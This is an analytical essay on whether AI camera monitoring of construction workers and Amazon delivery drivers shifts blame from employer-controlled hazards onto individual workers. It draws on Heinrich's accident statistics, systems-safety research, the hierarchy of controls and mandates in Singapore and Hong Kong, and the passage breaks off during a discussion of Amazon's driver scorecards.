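# How AI Safety Monitoring of Workers Can Shift Blame from Hazards to Individuals

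## Unsafe acts, hazards and what it means to shift blame downward

Employers on building sites, in warehouses and in vehicle fleets now use software to check whether people work safely. A *monitor* is a system that uses cameras, sensors or logs to check workers' conduct automatically. When it detects an unsafe act or a broken rule, it creates a record called a *flag*. An *unsafe act* is something a worker does or fails to do that raises the risk of injury, such as working at height without a harness. A *hazard* is a condition of the workplace or the job that can cause injury, such as an unguarded edge or an excessive pace of work, and the employer normally controls it. Critics suspect that monitors cause a *downward shift*, in which blame, cost or the duty to act moves from those who control a hazard to those who face it.

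Many AI safety monitoring systems on industrial sites use computer vision, software that extracts information from images and video. According to *Five Pitfalls That Can Derail AI-Powered Safety Programs*, a 2026 trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, these systems can run on a plant's existing cameras and look for both unsafe conditions and unsafe behaviour. In warehouses, the data often come from the work itself. *Artificial intelligence for worker management* (Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, 2022), written for the EU's workplace safety agency, describes systems that track how long workers take over an order, along with their movements, mistakes and breaks. Employers still used these systems fairly rarely in 2022, and mainly to raise productivity. In vehicles, cameras point at the road and the driver, and electronic logs record driving hours.

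### One fall, two descriptions

Suppose a roofer laying membrane on a flat roof steps back and falls over the edge. The roofer wasn't wearing a harness, and the edge had no guardrail. Either one would probably have prevented the injury. If the employer focuses on the missing harness, the remedy is a reminder, a training session or a written warning, and perhaps a camera that detects harnesses. If it focuses on the missing guardrail, it orders one, which will also protect the next person on that roof.

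Falls of this kind cause a large share of construction deaths. *Construction Guardrails*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reports 975 deaths in American construction in 2008. Falls caused 336 of them, and 113 of those were falls over a roof edge, through a roof or floor opening, or through a skylight.

### Heinrich's 88 percent

Blaming accidents on workers' actions has a long history. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, attributed 88% of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and called the remaining 2% unpreventable. He drew on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records.

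Nobody can now find Heinrich's files, so Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, went through all four editions of his book to see how the cases became percentages. He found that the percentages depend heavily on a coding rule. Heinrich charged each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both, so he would have had to drop one of the two true descriptions of the roofer's accident. When he chose a remedy, he looked for the nearest cause that was easiest to prevent.

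Figures from Pennsylvania, which Manuele also cites, show the effect of the rule. Among 91,773 injury cases from 1953, hazardous conditions played a part in 92% of the nonfatal injuries and 94% of the deaths, and unsafe acts in 93% and 97%. When coders could record both causes, they nearly always did. Heinrich's 88% therefore seems largely to reflect his preference for recording the unsafe act when both were present.

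The reports behind the figure were weak too. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that Heinrich relied on supervisors' accounts, and that some supervisors had an interest in blaming the employee. Manuele read more than 1,700 incident reports by supervisors and investigation teams and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

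In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for insurance statisticians that came before his book, Heinrich complained that the official codes classified injuries by machine. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and got hurt, the clerk entered a lathe accident, and an engineer who read the statistics couldn't learn why it happened. Heinrich wanted the entry to read "disregard of instruction". His complaint was fair, but his own entry leaves out why the worker took the guard off. Bruce Main, who runs a design safety firm, gave Safety+Health the example of a machine that a worker can clear only by defeating its interlock, the device that stops the machine when someone opens it.

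Some criticism of Heinrich has been careless. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, found that modern critics seldom ask why his views made sense to him in his own time, though they tell investigators to ask this about workers. Heinrich's eighth axiom, as Safety+Health quotes it, is that management has the best opportunity to prevent accidents "and therefore should assume the responsibility".

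Heinrich's other famous ratio matters for monitors because they mostly count small events. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and 1 causes a major one. Many safety managers concluded that cutting the small events would cut the serious ones in proportion. Manuele's counterexample is a worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor, who by Heinrich's ratio would have ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. Manuele also cites American insurance data from 1999 to 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. A site manager who halves the number of flags therefore cannot assume that the risk of a fatal fall has halved.

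### Behaviour-based safety

Heinrich's figure became the usual justification for behaviour-based safety, which observes workers' acts and corrects them through feedback. Basford (2017), in *The Heinrich Model*, traces the method to B. F. Skinner's psychology as well, in which consequences make a behaviour more or less likely. Praise is supposed to work better than punishment, because people who fear punishment do only the minimum needed to comply. A camera that checks for harnesses automates the observation, and the supervisor who reviews the flags with the roofer gives the feedback.

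The idea has defenders who can cite results. *Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach*, a paper on construction workers, cites positive outcomes but also an objection from earlier researchers, Lingard and Rowlinson, that safe behaviour is achievable only once a basic safety infrastructure is in place. On the roof, that means the rail, or at least a sound anchor point to clip to. Injury figures may also be unreliable. EHS Today's *United Steelworkers* (2005) reported the union's charge that DuPont's behaviour-based programme encouraged people not to report injuries. The union made that accusation in a labour dispute, but it is easy to believe that people report fewer injuries where reporting gets them into trouble.

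Krause, a leading advocate of the method, wrote in 1990 that 80% to 90% of incidents come from behaviour. By 2005, he had called the split between behaviour and equipment "not useful" and possibly harmful, in a passage that Manuele quotes. Yet *Development and validation of an unsafe behavior checklist for workers*, from 2024, still opens by attributing most industrial accidents to workers' unsafe behaviour.

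### Acts that earlier decisions shape

Researchers in the rival tradition start from the same unsafe act and ask what came before it. The British psychologist James Reason contrasted a person approach, which blames the person closest to the error, with a system approach, which looks at everything that contributed. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, quotes his premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected" even in the best organisations. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of people at the front line. Others are latent conditions such as poor design, gaps in supervision, unworkable procedures and inadequate tools, which may go unnoticed for years.

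Before the roofer went without a harness, an architect might have designed a flat roof with no parapet, and a contractor might have left edge protection out of the price to win the job. The schedule might then have slipped, so the crew started before anyone had fitted anchor points. The missing harness is the last of these problems and by far the easiest to photograph.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) gives a reason why the last step attracts the blame. He observed that people never follow rules quite to the letter. Whoever writes a procedure has one task in mind, while the person at work has several to do and little time. Civil servants who want to disrupt an office can do so just by following every rule. So after an accident, an investigator can almost always find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. Rasmussen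 was therefore not surprised that accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70% to 80% of cases.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and operations had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how their choices combined. He described a general drift in which pressure for efficiency and people's tendency to save effort move work towards the limit of what is safe, while safety campaigns push back. On this account, a harness camera, like a safety campaign, counters the drift among workers but leaves the schedule unchanged.

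AI monitors usually flag workers by comparing their conduct with a written rule, but Rasmussen held that a task instruction is an unreliable standard for judging conduct in actual work. His objection applies less to rules about open roof edges, where the rule and common sense agree, than to rules about speed, posture or the order of steps.

The logic of the systems view is stronger than the evidence for it. *Effects of human and organizational deficiencies on workers' safety behavior*, a study of accidents at an Iranian mine, found that organisational deficiencies had a direct effect on unsafe acts, but that result comes from a statistical model of past accidents, not from a test of changing the organisation. W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, taught that 85% of problems are due to the system and 15% to the worker, a suspiciously round split. Manuele says those 1,700 reports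 led him to a similar conclusion, but he also found their information on causes mostly inadequate. Neither the 88% figure nor the 85% figure deserves much weight as a measurement.

The systems view shows that some people in the chain of decisions can change conditions that others can only cope with. It does not simply move the blame to managers. The managers at Zeebrugge were also under competitive pressure, and anyone who explains every act by an earlier decision can keep going past the contractor to the client, the lender and the market.

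### The hierarchy of controls at the roof edge

Safety engineers have a standard ranking of remedies, NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*. Its five levels, from generally most to least effective, are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. The roof examples come partly from *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, and partly from fall-specific lists by the standards body BSI and in Construction Superintendent's *Applying Hierarchy of Fall Protection Controls Saves Lives, Money*. The substitution example and the right-hand column are illustrations.

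| Level | At the roof edge | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Do the work at ground level, or design the roof with a parapet wall about 42 inches high | The client and designer, once |
| Substitution | Choose a roofing material that nobody has to unroll while walking backwards | The contractor, when planning the job |
| Engineering control | Fit a guardrail | The contractor, once per site |
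| Administrative control | Train the crew, set a rule, post a supervisor | Supervisor and roofer, every shift |
| Protective equipment | Wear a harness on a line too short to reach the edge, or one that stops a fall after it starts | The roofer, at every move |

Lower in the hierarchy of controls, safety depends on more people doing the right thing more often, and those people are increasingly the ones who would fall. A monitor that alerts someone to a missing harness is an administrative control that enforces the use of protective equipment, so on its own it works at the two weakest levels. A monitor that reports an open edge to the contractor, however, can prompt a repair near the top of the hierarchy. Rankings differ slightly, as Construction Superintendent puts administrative controls below harnesses, but all the lists put elimination first and physical barriers ahead of harnesses.

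A piece in Occupational Health & Safety (2025) complained that leading employers spend more than ever on protective equipment, yet the yearly number of fatal falls has not clearly dropped. It recommended stricter use of the hierarchy of controls.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Arguments about the roofer go wrong partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that someone's act or omission helped cause the fall, which is true of the roofer, the contractor and perhaps the architect. It can mean that someone deserves blame, which requires that they could fairly have been expected to act otherwise. It can mean legal liability, which depends on statute and contract and can apply to a party who did nothing blameworthy. And it can mean having the duty to fix the problem, which belongs to whoever has the power to fix it. Heinrich separated the first meaning from the last, attributing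 the cause to the worker and the duty of prevention to management. People who later quoted his 88% figure mostly left out management's duty.

A flag records at most a cause, which doesn't establish who is to blame. "No harness at 10:42" doesn't show whether the roofer had anywhere to clip on, or who should have fitted the rail. Someone who sends a warning letter based on the flag alone is blaming the roofer without considering who was responsible.

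Just culture is the name safety specialists give to rules for deciding when a worker deserves blame. It took hold in aviation and hospitals, where managers needed staff to report mistakes and knew they wouldn't if every report brought punishment. But a promise never to punish anyone would have excused recklessness. The usual version distinguishes slips, risky habits and conscious disregard of a serious danger. A roofer who forgets to clip on after lunch has slipped, and the manager should offer support and look for a way to make forgetting harmless. A roofer who leaves the harness off because the line doesn't reach the work, as the whole crew does, has a risky habit and needs coaching and a longer line. Only a roofer who ignores a working harness and a clear instruction for a dare deserves discipline. A common check is to imagine another competent person in the same situation. If that person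 would probably have done the same, the worker should not be blamed.

Manuele quotes a stricter rule from the US Department of Energy's manual for its accident-analysis method, the management oversight and risk tree. Under this rule, nobody should attribute an unsafe act to a front-line employee until the hazard analysis, the direction from managers or supervisors, and the safety review of procedures have all proved adequate. The burden of proof therefore starts with the employer. Manuele describes a worker who died after entering an enclosed area without the required test for toxic gas. Supervisors had condoned skipping the test, management had declined to replace a decaying alarm system, and cost cuts had removed a third of the maintenance staff. The worker broke the testing requirement and so contributed to the death, but under the Energy Department's rule nobody could yet attribute the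 unsafe act to the worker.

### How a downward shift would show

The suspicion about monitors is only useful if evidence could prove it wrong, and there are three places to look.

One way monitoring can shift blame downward is through the record it creates. If a roof has an open edge and three people without harnesses, a skewed monitor flags the three people but not the edge. Evidence against a shift would be a monitor that flags open edges as readily as missing harnesses, or that records the state of the edge with every harness flag.

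Another kind of evidence is how workers are penalized. If monitoring shifts blame, we would expect workers to be warned, lose bonuses or be dismissed over events in which the employer's own preventive steps had failed. Discipline alone proves little, since some of it may be deserved. The claim would be weaker if employers reserved penalties for reckless conduct, or if they also recorded hazard flags in the files of the managers who control those hazards.

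The last is repair. If the duty to act shifts downward, employers fix fewer hazards, or fix them later, than they would without the monitor. Monitoring can also lead them to fix more hazards, or fix them sooner. The 2026 trade article on AI safety programmes warns against using the data to blame people. It says that when the software repeatedly detects workers bending awkwardly to handle materials, managers should ask why the process requires the bending. If flags regularly led to that question and then to a new layout, the claim of a downward shift would fail where it matters most for injuries.

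All three questions require a comparison with the period before monitoring. Supervisors already tended to blame workers in their reports in the 1920s, so monitoring records with the same tendency may only be continuing an old bias. Video could even correct that bias if it showed the missing guardrail behind the roofer. A drop in injuries would not settle whether blame has shifted, because workers can become more careful around a hazard that nobody has removed. The three answers may also differ. For example, an employer could discipline roofers unfairly because of flags and still put up a rail after the twentieth flag from the same roof.

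## What construction site cameras record and what they leave out

An AI monitor may flag a roofer's missing harness more readily than an open roof edge, depending on what its makers trained it to detect. The trade publication Construction Briefing describes a simple system in which an automated voice on the loudspeakers reminds everyone on a building site to wear protective equipment after a man takes off his hard hat. A director of the security firm Kingdom Systems watches the site from Merseyside, 600 miles away, on a screen where a box below each person turns green if they have a hard hat and a high-visibility vest.

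In most site systems, cameras send video to a computer on the site or in the cloud, where software detects the things it is trained to recognise, such as a person, a head, a helmet or an excavator. A rule check then looks for forbidden combinations: a head with no helmet, a person at height with no harness, or a person on foot inside the exclusion zone around a crane or machine. When the software finds one, it saves a flag with the time, the place and an image or clip. It may also sound an alarm, message a supervisor and add the event to a report.

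The record can miss a hazard at any of these steps. The software may never have learned to recognise an open edge, or nobody may have written a rule about edges. The clip is also short. For tower cranes, the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption* recommends keeping video from 15 seconds before someone enters the danger zone until 10 seconds after it clears. That is enough to show who walked under the load, but not the earlier decision to put the walkway there.

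### ConstructAI and its "violation personnel"

*ConstructAI*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues for the AI conference AAAI, describes a more ambitious system that has run on Chinese building and power-grid sites since early 2024. Each worker wears a helmet camera that streams video, and fixed cameras and drones cover the rest of the site. The system labels each stream with a worker ID, the type of task and the time. Small models on the site check the video for urgent dangers, such as climbing without a harness. Larger models in the cloud are given a written question, such as whether the worker is wearing a harness, then mark the relevant part of the video and match it to the regulations. The worker then gets a short explanation on a helmet display or phone, sometimes with a training clip.

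The system also generates a report that lists the project, the "violation personnel", the type of hazard, the risk level and the regulation, and prescribes a remedy. In one phase it recorded 929 violations by 168 workers in Suzhou, Shenzhen and Changzhou, an average of about 5.5 each. Zhang and colleagues say they anonymise the data before storing it in the cloud. But the system links violations to individual workers and sends them personal feedback, so someone can still work out who committed each violation.

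The paper's main example of a report is about water leaking around exposed electrical cables. It's good that the system caught this hazard, but nobody is obviously at fault. A plumber may have left a joint loose, an electrician may have left the cables bare, the main contractor may have scheduled both trades in the same corridor, or it may just have rained. The paper doesn't explain whom the system names in such a case. Leaving the field for the responsible person blank would do no harm, but somebody may feel they have to fill it in, probably with the name of the worker whose helmet camera filmed the leak.

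The system assigns every violation to a responsible manager and tracks it until new video or a photograph confirms the problem has been fixed. Management therefore keeps the duty to act, at least on paper, but the violation goes on the worker's record. In another of the paper's cases, workers from an outside firm were working at height in Suzhou without safety belts. The system classed this as a major risk and sent warnings to the whole project team. The account of the case doesn't cover whether there was a guardrail or anything to clip a belt to.

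### What ConstructAI's results can support

The share of violations that were corrected rose from 2.3% (21 of 929) before the system to 75.8% (910 of 1,200) after it. Some of that increase is probably real, since a supervisor who gets an alert within ten seconds can act on it. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the low starting figure to poor traceability, which suggests that people also corrected violations before without anyone logging it. The paper is also inconsistent about the 929 violations. In the introduction, they are what the system recorded, but in the results, they are the total from before the system arrived.

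The paper also reports 45% fewer repeat violations, but it gives no earlier figure, and it's hard to see how inspectors could have counted repeats when the old method had no way of tracking them. The claim of 36% fewer minor injuries appears only in the introduction. The results section reports a 35% fall in the "incident rate", from 5.7 to 3.7 per 1,000 hours worked, but these incidents can't all be injuries. At 5.7 per 1,000 hours, someone working 2,000 hours a year would have about eleven incidents. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025), from the British workplace safety regulator, estimates that about 2.5% of construction workers suffer a non-fatal injury at work in a year, so the Chinese incidents must mostly be much smaller events.

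All of these results compare sites before and after the system was introduced, with no control group of similar sites that went without it over the same months. Incidents could also fall because a project moves from steelwork at height to fitting out interiors, because crews leave, or because a firm that buys helmet cameras may be tightening its safety rules in other ways too. One of the paper's six authors also works for Huafeng Technology, the Nanjing company where the system made one of the detections featured in the paper.

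For the question of blame, the most useful figure missing from the paper is a breakdown of the 910 corrections by type. A roofer clipping on a harness counts as one correction, and so does a contractor fitting a rail along the whole roof. The average delay before a correction fell from about 340 minutes to about 15. Fifteen minutes is plenty of time to clip on a harness but not much time to install edge protection, so my guess is that most of the corrections were changes in what a worker was doing.

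The system also cut the time people spent on inspections from about 12,000 hours a year to 4,800. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the spare hours for planning and training. A firm could instead keep the savings, leaving fewer people to walk the roof and notice that there was nowhere to clip on a harness.

### What researchers teach cameras to find

ConstructAI is only one system, but the wider research has the same tendency. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Construction Health and Safety Management* (Gbiengu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 181 studies and sorted them by subject.

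| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Predicting or detecting accidents, such as falls and collisions | 49 |
| Protective equipment | 36 |
| Posture and physical strain | 28 |
| Safety inspections, including hazards and unsafe conditions | 24 |
| Fatigue | 20 |
| Workers' behaviour | 13 |
| Safety training | 11 |

By this count, 108 of the 181 studies (60%) deal with what workers wear, how they move, how tired they are, how they behave or what they have learned. The 24 inspection studies are the only group whose definition explicitly includes unsafe conditions, and that group also covers broken safety rules. The line between monitoring workers and monitoring hazards isn't perfectly sharp, since a finding about posture can lead a manager to change the task, and a finding about fatigue can lead to shorter shifts. More than half of the research (53%) took place in laboratories, which lack site pressures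 such as a subcontractor running late.

None of the seven subjects is management, staffing or the schedule, partly because Gbiengu and colleagues excluded studies of project scheduling and cost estimation as "non-safety" applications. That's a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but it means that people who study how a compressed schedule leads to falls may end up in a different literature from the people who build the cameras.

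The training images have a similar slant. Mohy, Bassioni and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Enabled Computer Vision Model for Automated Safety Compliance*, compared the main public collections. SHEL5K has 5,000 images labelled for helmets, heads, faces and people. MOCS has more than 40,000 images from 174 sites, labelled for 13 types of moving object, so it has no label for guardrails. The largest categories in SODA are workers, protective equipment and machinery.

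Monitoring software checks for helmets more than guardrails partly because of priorities and partly because missing helmets are easier to detect. A helmet belongs on a head, so once the software finds a head, it can check there. To detect a missing guardrail, it has to identify a line in the picture as the edge of a floor and recognize that there is a drop beyond it with no barrier in between. Anchor points are also hard to check because they are small and most roofs have them only in certain places.

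Some monitoring features are named after a hazard but described as checks on what workers do. Ailytics' *AiSafety*, which the company says is pre-approved under Hong Kong's construction technology fund, includes "Open Edge Detection", described as making sure that workers don't jump over barricades. Johnson Controls' *AI-powered centralized safety monitoring* offers "scaffolding safety monitoring", which the company explains as detecting a person working at height without a harness. A buyer who read only the feature names might think that these products check the edge and the scaffold.

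### Detection set against the causes of death

Cameras do look for serious hazards. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Safety Stand-Down highlights fall hazards in construction* (2026), 1,034 people died in private-sector construction in the United States in 2024. Falls, slips and trips killed 389 of them, and 95.9% of those 389 fell to a lower level. Construction Dive published the full breakdown from the same census, and it matches what the products look for fairly well. The right-hand column below draws on the two product descriptions and the Hong Kong engineers' guide.

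| Cause of death, US construction, 2024 | Deaths | What site monitors typically check |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, slips and trips | 389 | Harnesses, crossing of barricades |
| Transport | 244 | People near machines, seat belts, phones, speeding on site |
| Harmful substances and environments | 187 | Little by camera; gas detectors in confined spaces |
| Contact with objects and equipment | 161 | People under loads or near machines, helmets |
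| Violence | 46 | Nothing specific |
| Explosions and fires | 5 | Little by camera |

Falls account for an even larger share of construction deaths in Britain. HSE classified 53% of construction deaths over five years as falls from height, and Clark reports in *Construction deaths halve in two years* that falls caused 12 of the 25 deaths in the year to March 2026. So a camera that persuades workers to clip on their safety lines addresses the industry's leading cause of death.

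But "fall" describes how someone died, not why. The official tables don't show how many of the 389 fell where a guardrail was missing, or how many had a harness but nothing to attach it to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) lists 666 fatal falls to a lower level across all American industries. In 64 of them, the structure or equipment collapsed, which no harness check would catch.

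Clark also reports that 46% of the people who died in British construction over the past five years were self-employed. Some of them worked on large sites, but many self-employed builders do small jobs that helmet cameras are unlikely to cover.

### What footage of a fatal fall would show

Suppose the roofer from the earlier example dies, and an investigator has the footage from every camera on the site. The table lists the facts the investigator would want and the most likely place to find each one.

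| Fact | Where an investigator would find it |
|---|---|
| The roofer had no harness on | In the footage, and most systems would have flagged it |
| The edge had no guardrail | In the footage, but flagged only if the software checks edges |
| The roof had no anchor point within reach | Perhaps in the footage; the drawings and installation records would settle it |
| The crew started before the anchors arrived | Delivery notes and the site diary |
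| The contractor had moved the deadline forward | The schedule and its earlier versions |
| The subcontract price left out edge protection | The bid and the contract |
| The foreman had told the crew to hurry | Workmates, or messages on a phone |
| The roofer had asked for a longer line | Workmates, or nobody |

An automatic report would normally contain only the top line. The missing guardrail is in the picture, but the system doesn't check for it. Better software could fix that, but no camera could record the facts further down, such as the subcontract price.

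RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026) reports a speech by Thomas Ho, who chairs the city's Construction Industry Council. By late August, there had been 15 fatal accidents on Hong Kong sites in 2026, as many as in all of 2025. Ho called the rush to finish the "number one killer" and blamed it for all 15. He said many of the jobs weren't urgent, but everyone "from the top all the way down to the foreman" kept telling people to hurry up. His claim comes from a speech, not from investigation reports, and a single cause for all 15 accidents seems too neat. But if he is even half right, instructions that a camera wouldn't pick up were a major cause of these deaths.

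### Guardrails, blocked passages and other things cameras can catch

Cameras can also watch hazards, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Researchers have been using them that way for years. Mohy and colleagues cite a 2018 project that trained software to find guardrails, using 6,000 images made by placing three-dimensional models of guardrails in front of real backgrounds. Their own collection has 55,594 images in 28 categories, including scaffolding and other hazards. They chose the categories by analysing the American regulator's reports of severe injuries, which seems much better than choosing the objects that are easiest to label.

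ConstructAI's makers also included site conditions in their training descriptions, with sample labels such as "safety barrier missing in the background". The barrier is described as background because each description starts with a worker or a machine and then adds the surroundings. A system that can write this label could still include the missing barrier in its report, either beside the worker's name or in place of it.

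Cameras also catch things that inspectors miss. Inspectors visit each part of a site only now and then, and a hazard such as the leak may come and go within an hour. Zhang and colleagues report that manual inspection covered about 40% of sites, while their system covered more than 90%. The system also spotted a power tool left partly plugged in, which people could easily overlook on a walk-round. In Singapore, the contractors' association SCAL promotes 360-degree cameras that inspectors use to record building defects and spot hazards.

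The Hong Kong engineers' guide goes further, because it covers more than cameras. Gas detectors measure the air in confined spaces, regardless of what workers there are doing. A register warns managers when the certificate for a ladder or power tool is about to expire. The electronic permit system for dangerous jobs has a status for late approvals and alerts the safety officer to them. That comes close to recording management pressure, since a crew waiting for a signature has a reason to start without one.

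For AI cameras, the guide recommends saving the zone, the type of unsafe scenario and the number of people involved, and counting repeated unsafe acts by zone, trade and contractor. The list doesn't include workers' names. This is a much better design than one with a field for "violation personnel", because thirty harness flags in one zone look like a problem with the zone. But the guide also recommends wearable devices that record each worker's name, employer and location, so an employer using both could match names to camera flags by time and place.

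The guide puts flags for a missing helmet and for an obstruction on the floor in the same low tier, with the same follow-up: a reminder, a notification to the central platform, and, if the problem keeps happening, coaching by the supervisor and a short safety briefing. That works for helmets, but if the same passage is blocked every morning, the site probably has nowhere to put deliveries, which a briefing can't fix.

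The people who choose the categories, the report fields and the default follow-up mostly determine whether blame shifts to workers; the camera technology doesn't force it. At present, their choices tend to focus on workers' conduct more than on site conditions. Changing those choices would cost money and take some technical work, but less than inventing the cameras did.

### What Singapore and Hong Kong require

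Governments have started to make these choices too. Singapore has required video surveillance since June 2024 on building sites with contracts of S$5 million or more. The Ministry of Manpower's *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector* lists identifying risks, investigating incidents and deterring unsafe behaviour among the purposes. The rule doesn't require AI. It does specify where cameras must go, including lifting areas, excavations and anywhere a person could fall more than two metres, so they at least have to cover hazards. But in a guide to the rule, the Ministry of Manpower (2024) adds that cameras can influence workers "to operate in a safer manner", and doesn't say the same about contractors.

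Some sites go beyond the rule. Soh (2024) reported in *New HDB projects to use AI to boost worksite safety* that Singapore's public housing agency planned to add AI analysis to live video on more than 50 new projects, to look for unsafe conditions as well as unsafe behaviour.

Hong Kong started earlier, with a mandate that the Digital Policy Office's *Smart Site Safety System* dates to February 2023. The mandate covers public works contracts above HK$30 million, and the document also mentions subsidies for private projects. The Development Bureau (2022) said the cameras could record "the unsafe behaviours of workers" and send the record to the project team for immediate action. The bureau added three more types of device to its rules in July 2026, and the government wants the system to become standard on every site.

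The rule for private projects is narrower. Since July 2024 the city's Buildings Department has required alarms on mobile machinery and tower cranes for private projects above HK$30 million. The requirement first covered work on a building's main structure, then expanded a year later to other work such as foundations and demolition. The alarm must warn both the operator and anyone who comes too close. The department doesn't require the system to record anything, so an alarm can save someone's life without creating a record of anyone's behavior. The penalties fall on the contractor, who can face a fine of HK$150,000 and a year in prison for ignoring the condition without a reasonable excuse.

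About 80% of Hong Kong sites now have the system, and the construction accident rate fell by around 20% between 2023 and 2025. RTHK reports that Bernadette Linn, the secretary for development, credited much of the fall to the system, while the Hong Kong government's *Construction Safety Week 2026 promotes site safety* (2026) gives both figures without claiming that one caused the other. I prefer the more cautious account, because accident numbers can change a lot for other reasons. Construction deaths in Great Britain fell from 51 to 25 over two years, and HSE didn't credit cameras when it announced the latest figure. Hong Kong's deaths also rose in 2026 after its accident rate had been falling, which fits Manuele's warning that minor and fatal accidents don't rise and fall together, though with 15 deaths, chance could also explain much of the rise.

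The Construction Industry Council's *Safety-related Solutions Applicable to Renovation, Maintenance, Alteration and Addition (RMAA) Works* (2026) suggests cameras that monitor the condition of lifelines and scaffolding. It also suggests body cameras for the frontline staff who rely on this equipment, partly for what the Chinese text calls tracing responsibility. It doesn't suggest body cameras for whoever orders the scaffolding.

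### What the workers could add

Workers could help fill in the lower half of the fall table, but the people who evaluate these systems seldom ask them. Zhang and colleagues measured violations, costs, delays and audit results but reported no interviews with the 168 workers in their records. Mohy and colleagues do raise privacy and user acceptance, but mainly as obstacles to adoption. Ho cited a survey in which 14% of frontline workers and 6% of foremen didn't routinely reassess the risks as a job changed. This is another count of what workers fail to do, and it would have been more useful to know how many of them had time to reassess the risks.

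Asking workers would also test the flags. If thirty roofers took off their harnesses on the same roof, talking to a few of them would probably show whether the line was too short, the anchors were missing or the crew didn't like harnesses, and each problem calls for a different remedy. ConstructAI confirms a correction with new video or a photo, which can show that a roofer has clipped on but not why they had unclipped.

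Footage might also help workers. A helmet camera that records a roofer without a harness may also show that there was nowhere to clip one, which a supervisor would find harder to dispute than the roofer's word. But the roofer needs to see the footage before it is deleted. Singapore requires sites to keep ordinary recordings for at least 30 days, or 180 days after a reportable incident. A missing harness with no injury probably isn't a reportable incident, so the footage may be gone if the roofer gets a warning letter six weeks later.

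## How a camera flag becomes a mark against a driver

How a flag leads to a warning is better documented for drivers than for building workers, and best documented for Amazon's delivery vans in the United States. The drivers are employed by small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. In February 2021, Amazon announced that it would fit its vans with AI cameras from Netradyne. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) reported that more than half of the American fleet had them by that September, and put the programme at 2,000 contractors and 115,000 drivers. The digital rights group EFF described the consent form that came with the cameras as a choice between biometric surveillance and losing the job.

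### What sets off a flag, and who gets the video

The device sits on the windscreen, and its four lenses cover the road, the driver and both sides of the van. It records whenever the van is being driven, but most of the footage never leaves the device. Amazon's *Ground transportation privacy policy* (2023) lists the events that cause an upload, including a crash, hard braking, a missed stop sign, following too closely or a driver using a phone. For some of these events, the device also immediately plays a recorded instruction to the driver, such as "maintain safe distance".

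Amazon set exact thresholds for its camera flags, according to an internal document that Vice obtained in 2021. A following-distance flag required a gap of 0.6 seconds or less to the vehicle ahead, about 26 feet at 30 miles an hour. Few people would call that gap safe if the driver had chosen it. Drivers got a stop-sign flag for passing the sign without fully stopping. Distraction flags covered looking down, looking at a phone and talking on one.

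Footage that isn't uploaded automatically stays on the device until newer footage overwrites it. Until then, Amazon or the contractor can request it, for instance for an investigation. Under Amazon's 2023 notice, drivers whose cameras have the feature can upload footage themselves to document a safety concern or a delivery problem. TechSpot's *Amazon in-van surveillance under fire as videos appear on Reddit* reported that drivers could also request an upload. Insurers, courts and opposing parties in a lawsuit may receive footage too.

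Being able to request a recording does little for a driver who can't watch it. In Vice's *Amazon Told Drivers Not to Worry About In-Van Surveillance Cameras* (2023), a driver said that only Amazon, Netradyne and the contractor could see the clips, and Amazon's spokesperson said contractors could choose to share them. Drivers' access may have improved since. Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), by a former driver who is very critical of the cameras, describes clips going to the driver as well as to Amazon and the contractor.

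### The weekly scorecard

Amazon rated each driver every week as "fantastic", "good", "fair" or "poor", and combined the drivers' results into a scorecard for the contractor. In 2021, safety and compliance made up 40% of the contractor's score. The safety and compliance portion combined a smartphone app's measure of safe driving with rates for speeding, seat belts, distraction, following distance, and signs and signals. A contractor rated "fantastic" typically had no more than five following-distance flags per 100 trips. It also needed fewer than five distraction flags per 100 routes and no more than 50 sign and signal flags per 100 trips, with each red-light violation counting as ten stop-sign violations.

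These limits are tight for a small company. Suppose a contractor has 30 drivers, each working five routes a week. With 150 trips in total, it can stay within the limits with at most seven distraction flags a week. If one driver sings along to the radio and the software classifies the moving lips as a phone call twice a shift, that driver alone adds ten flags a week.

The rating affects how much Amazon pays its contractors. One contractor told Vice that a "fantastic" rating was worth an extra 15 cents a package, so a company delivering 20,000 packages a week would lose $3,000 a week by missing it. Contractors use that money for repairs, support staff and drivers' bonuses. An owner in Washington state said a company without the bonus goes out of business. After watching about a dozen clips of someone driving without a seat belt, another owner texted the whole team that anyone with a single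 Netradyne flag would lose their incentive.

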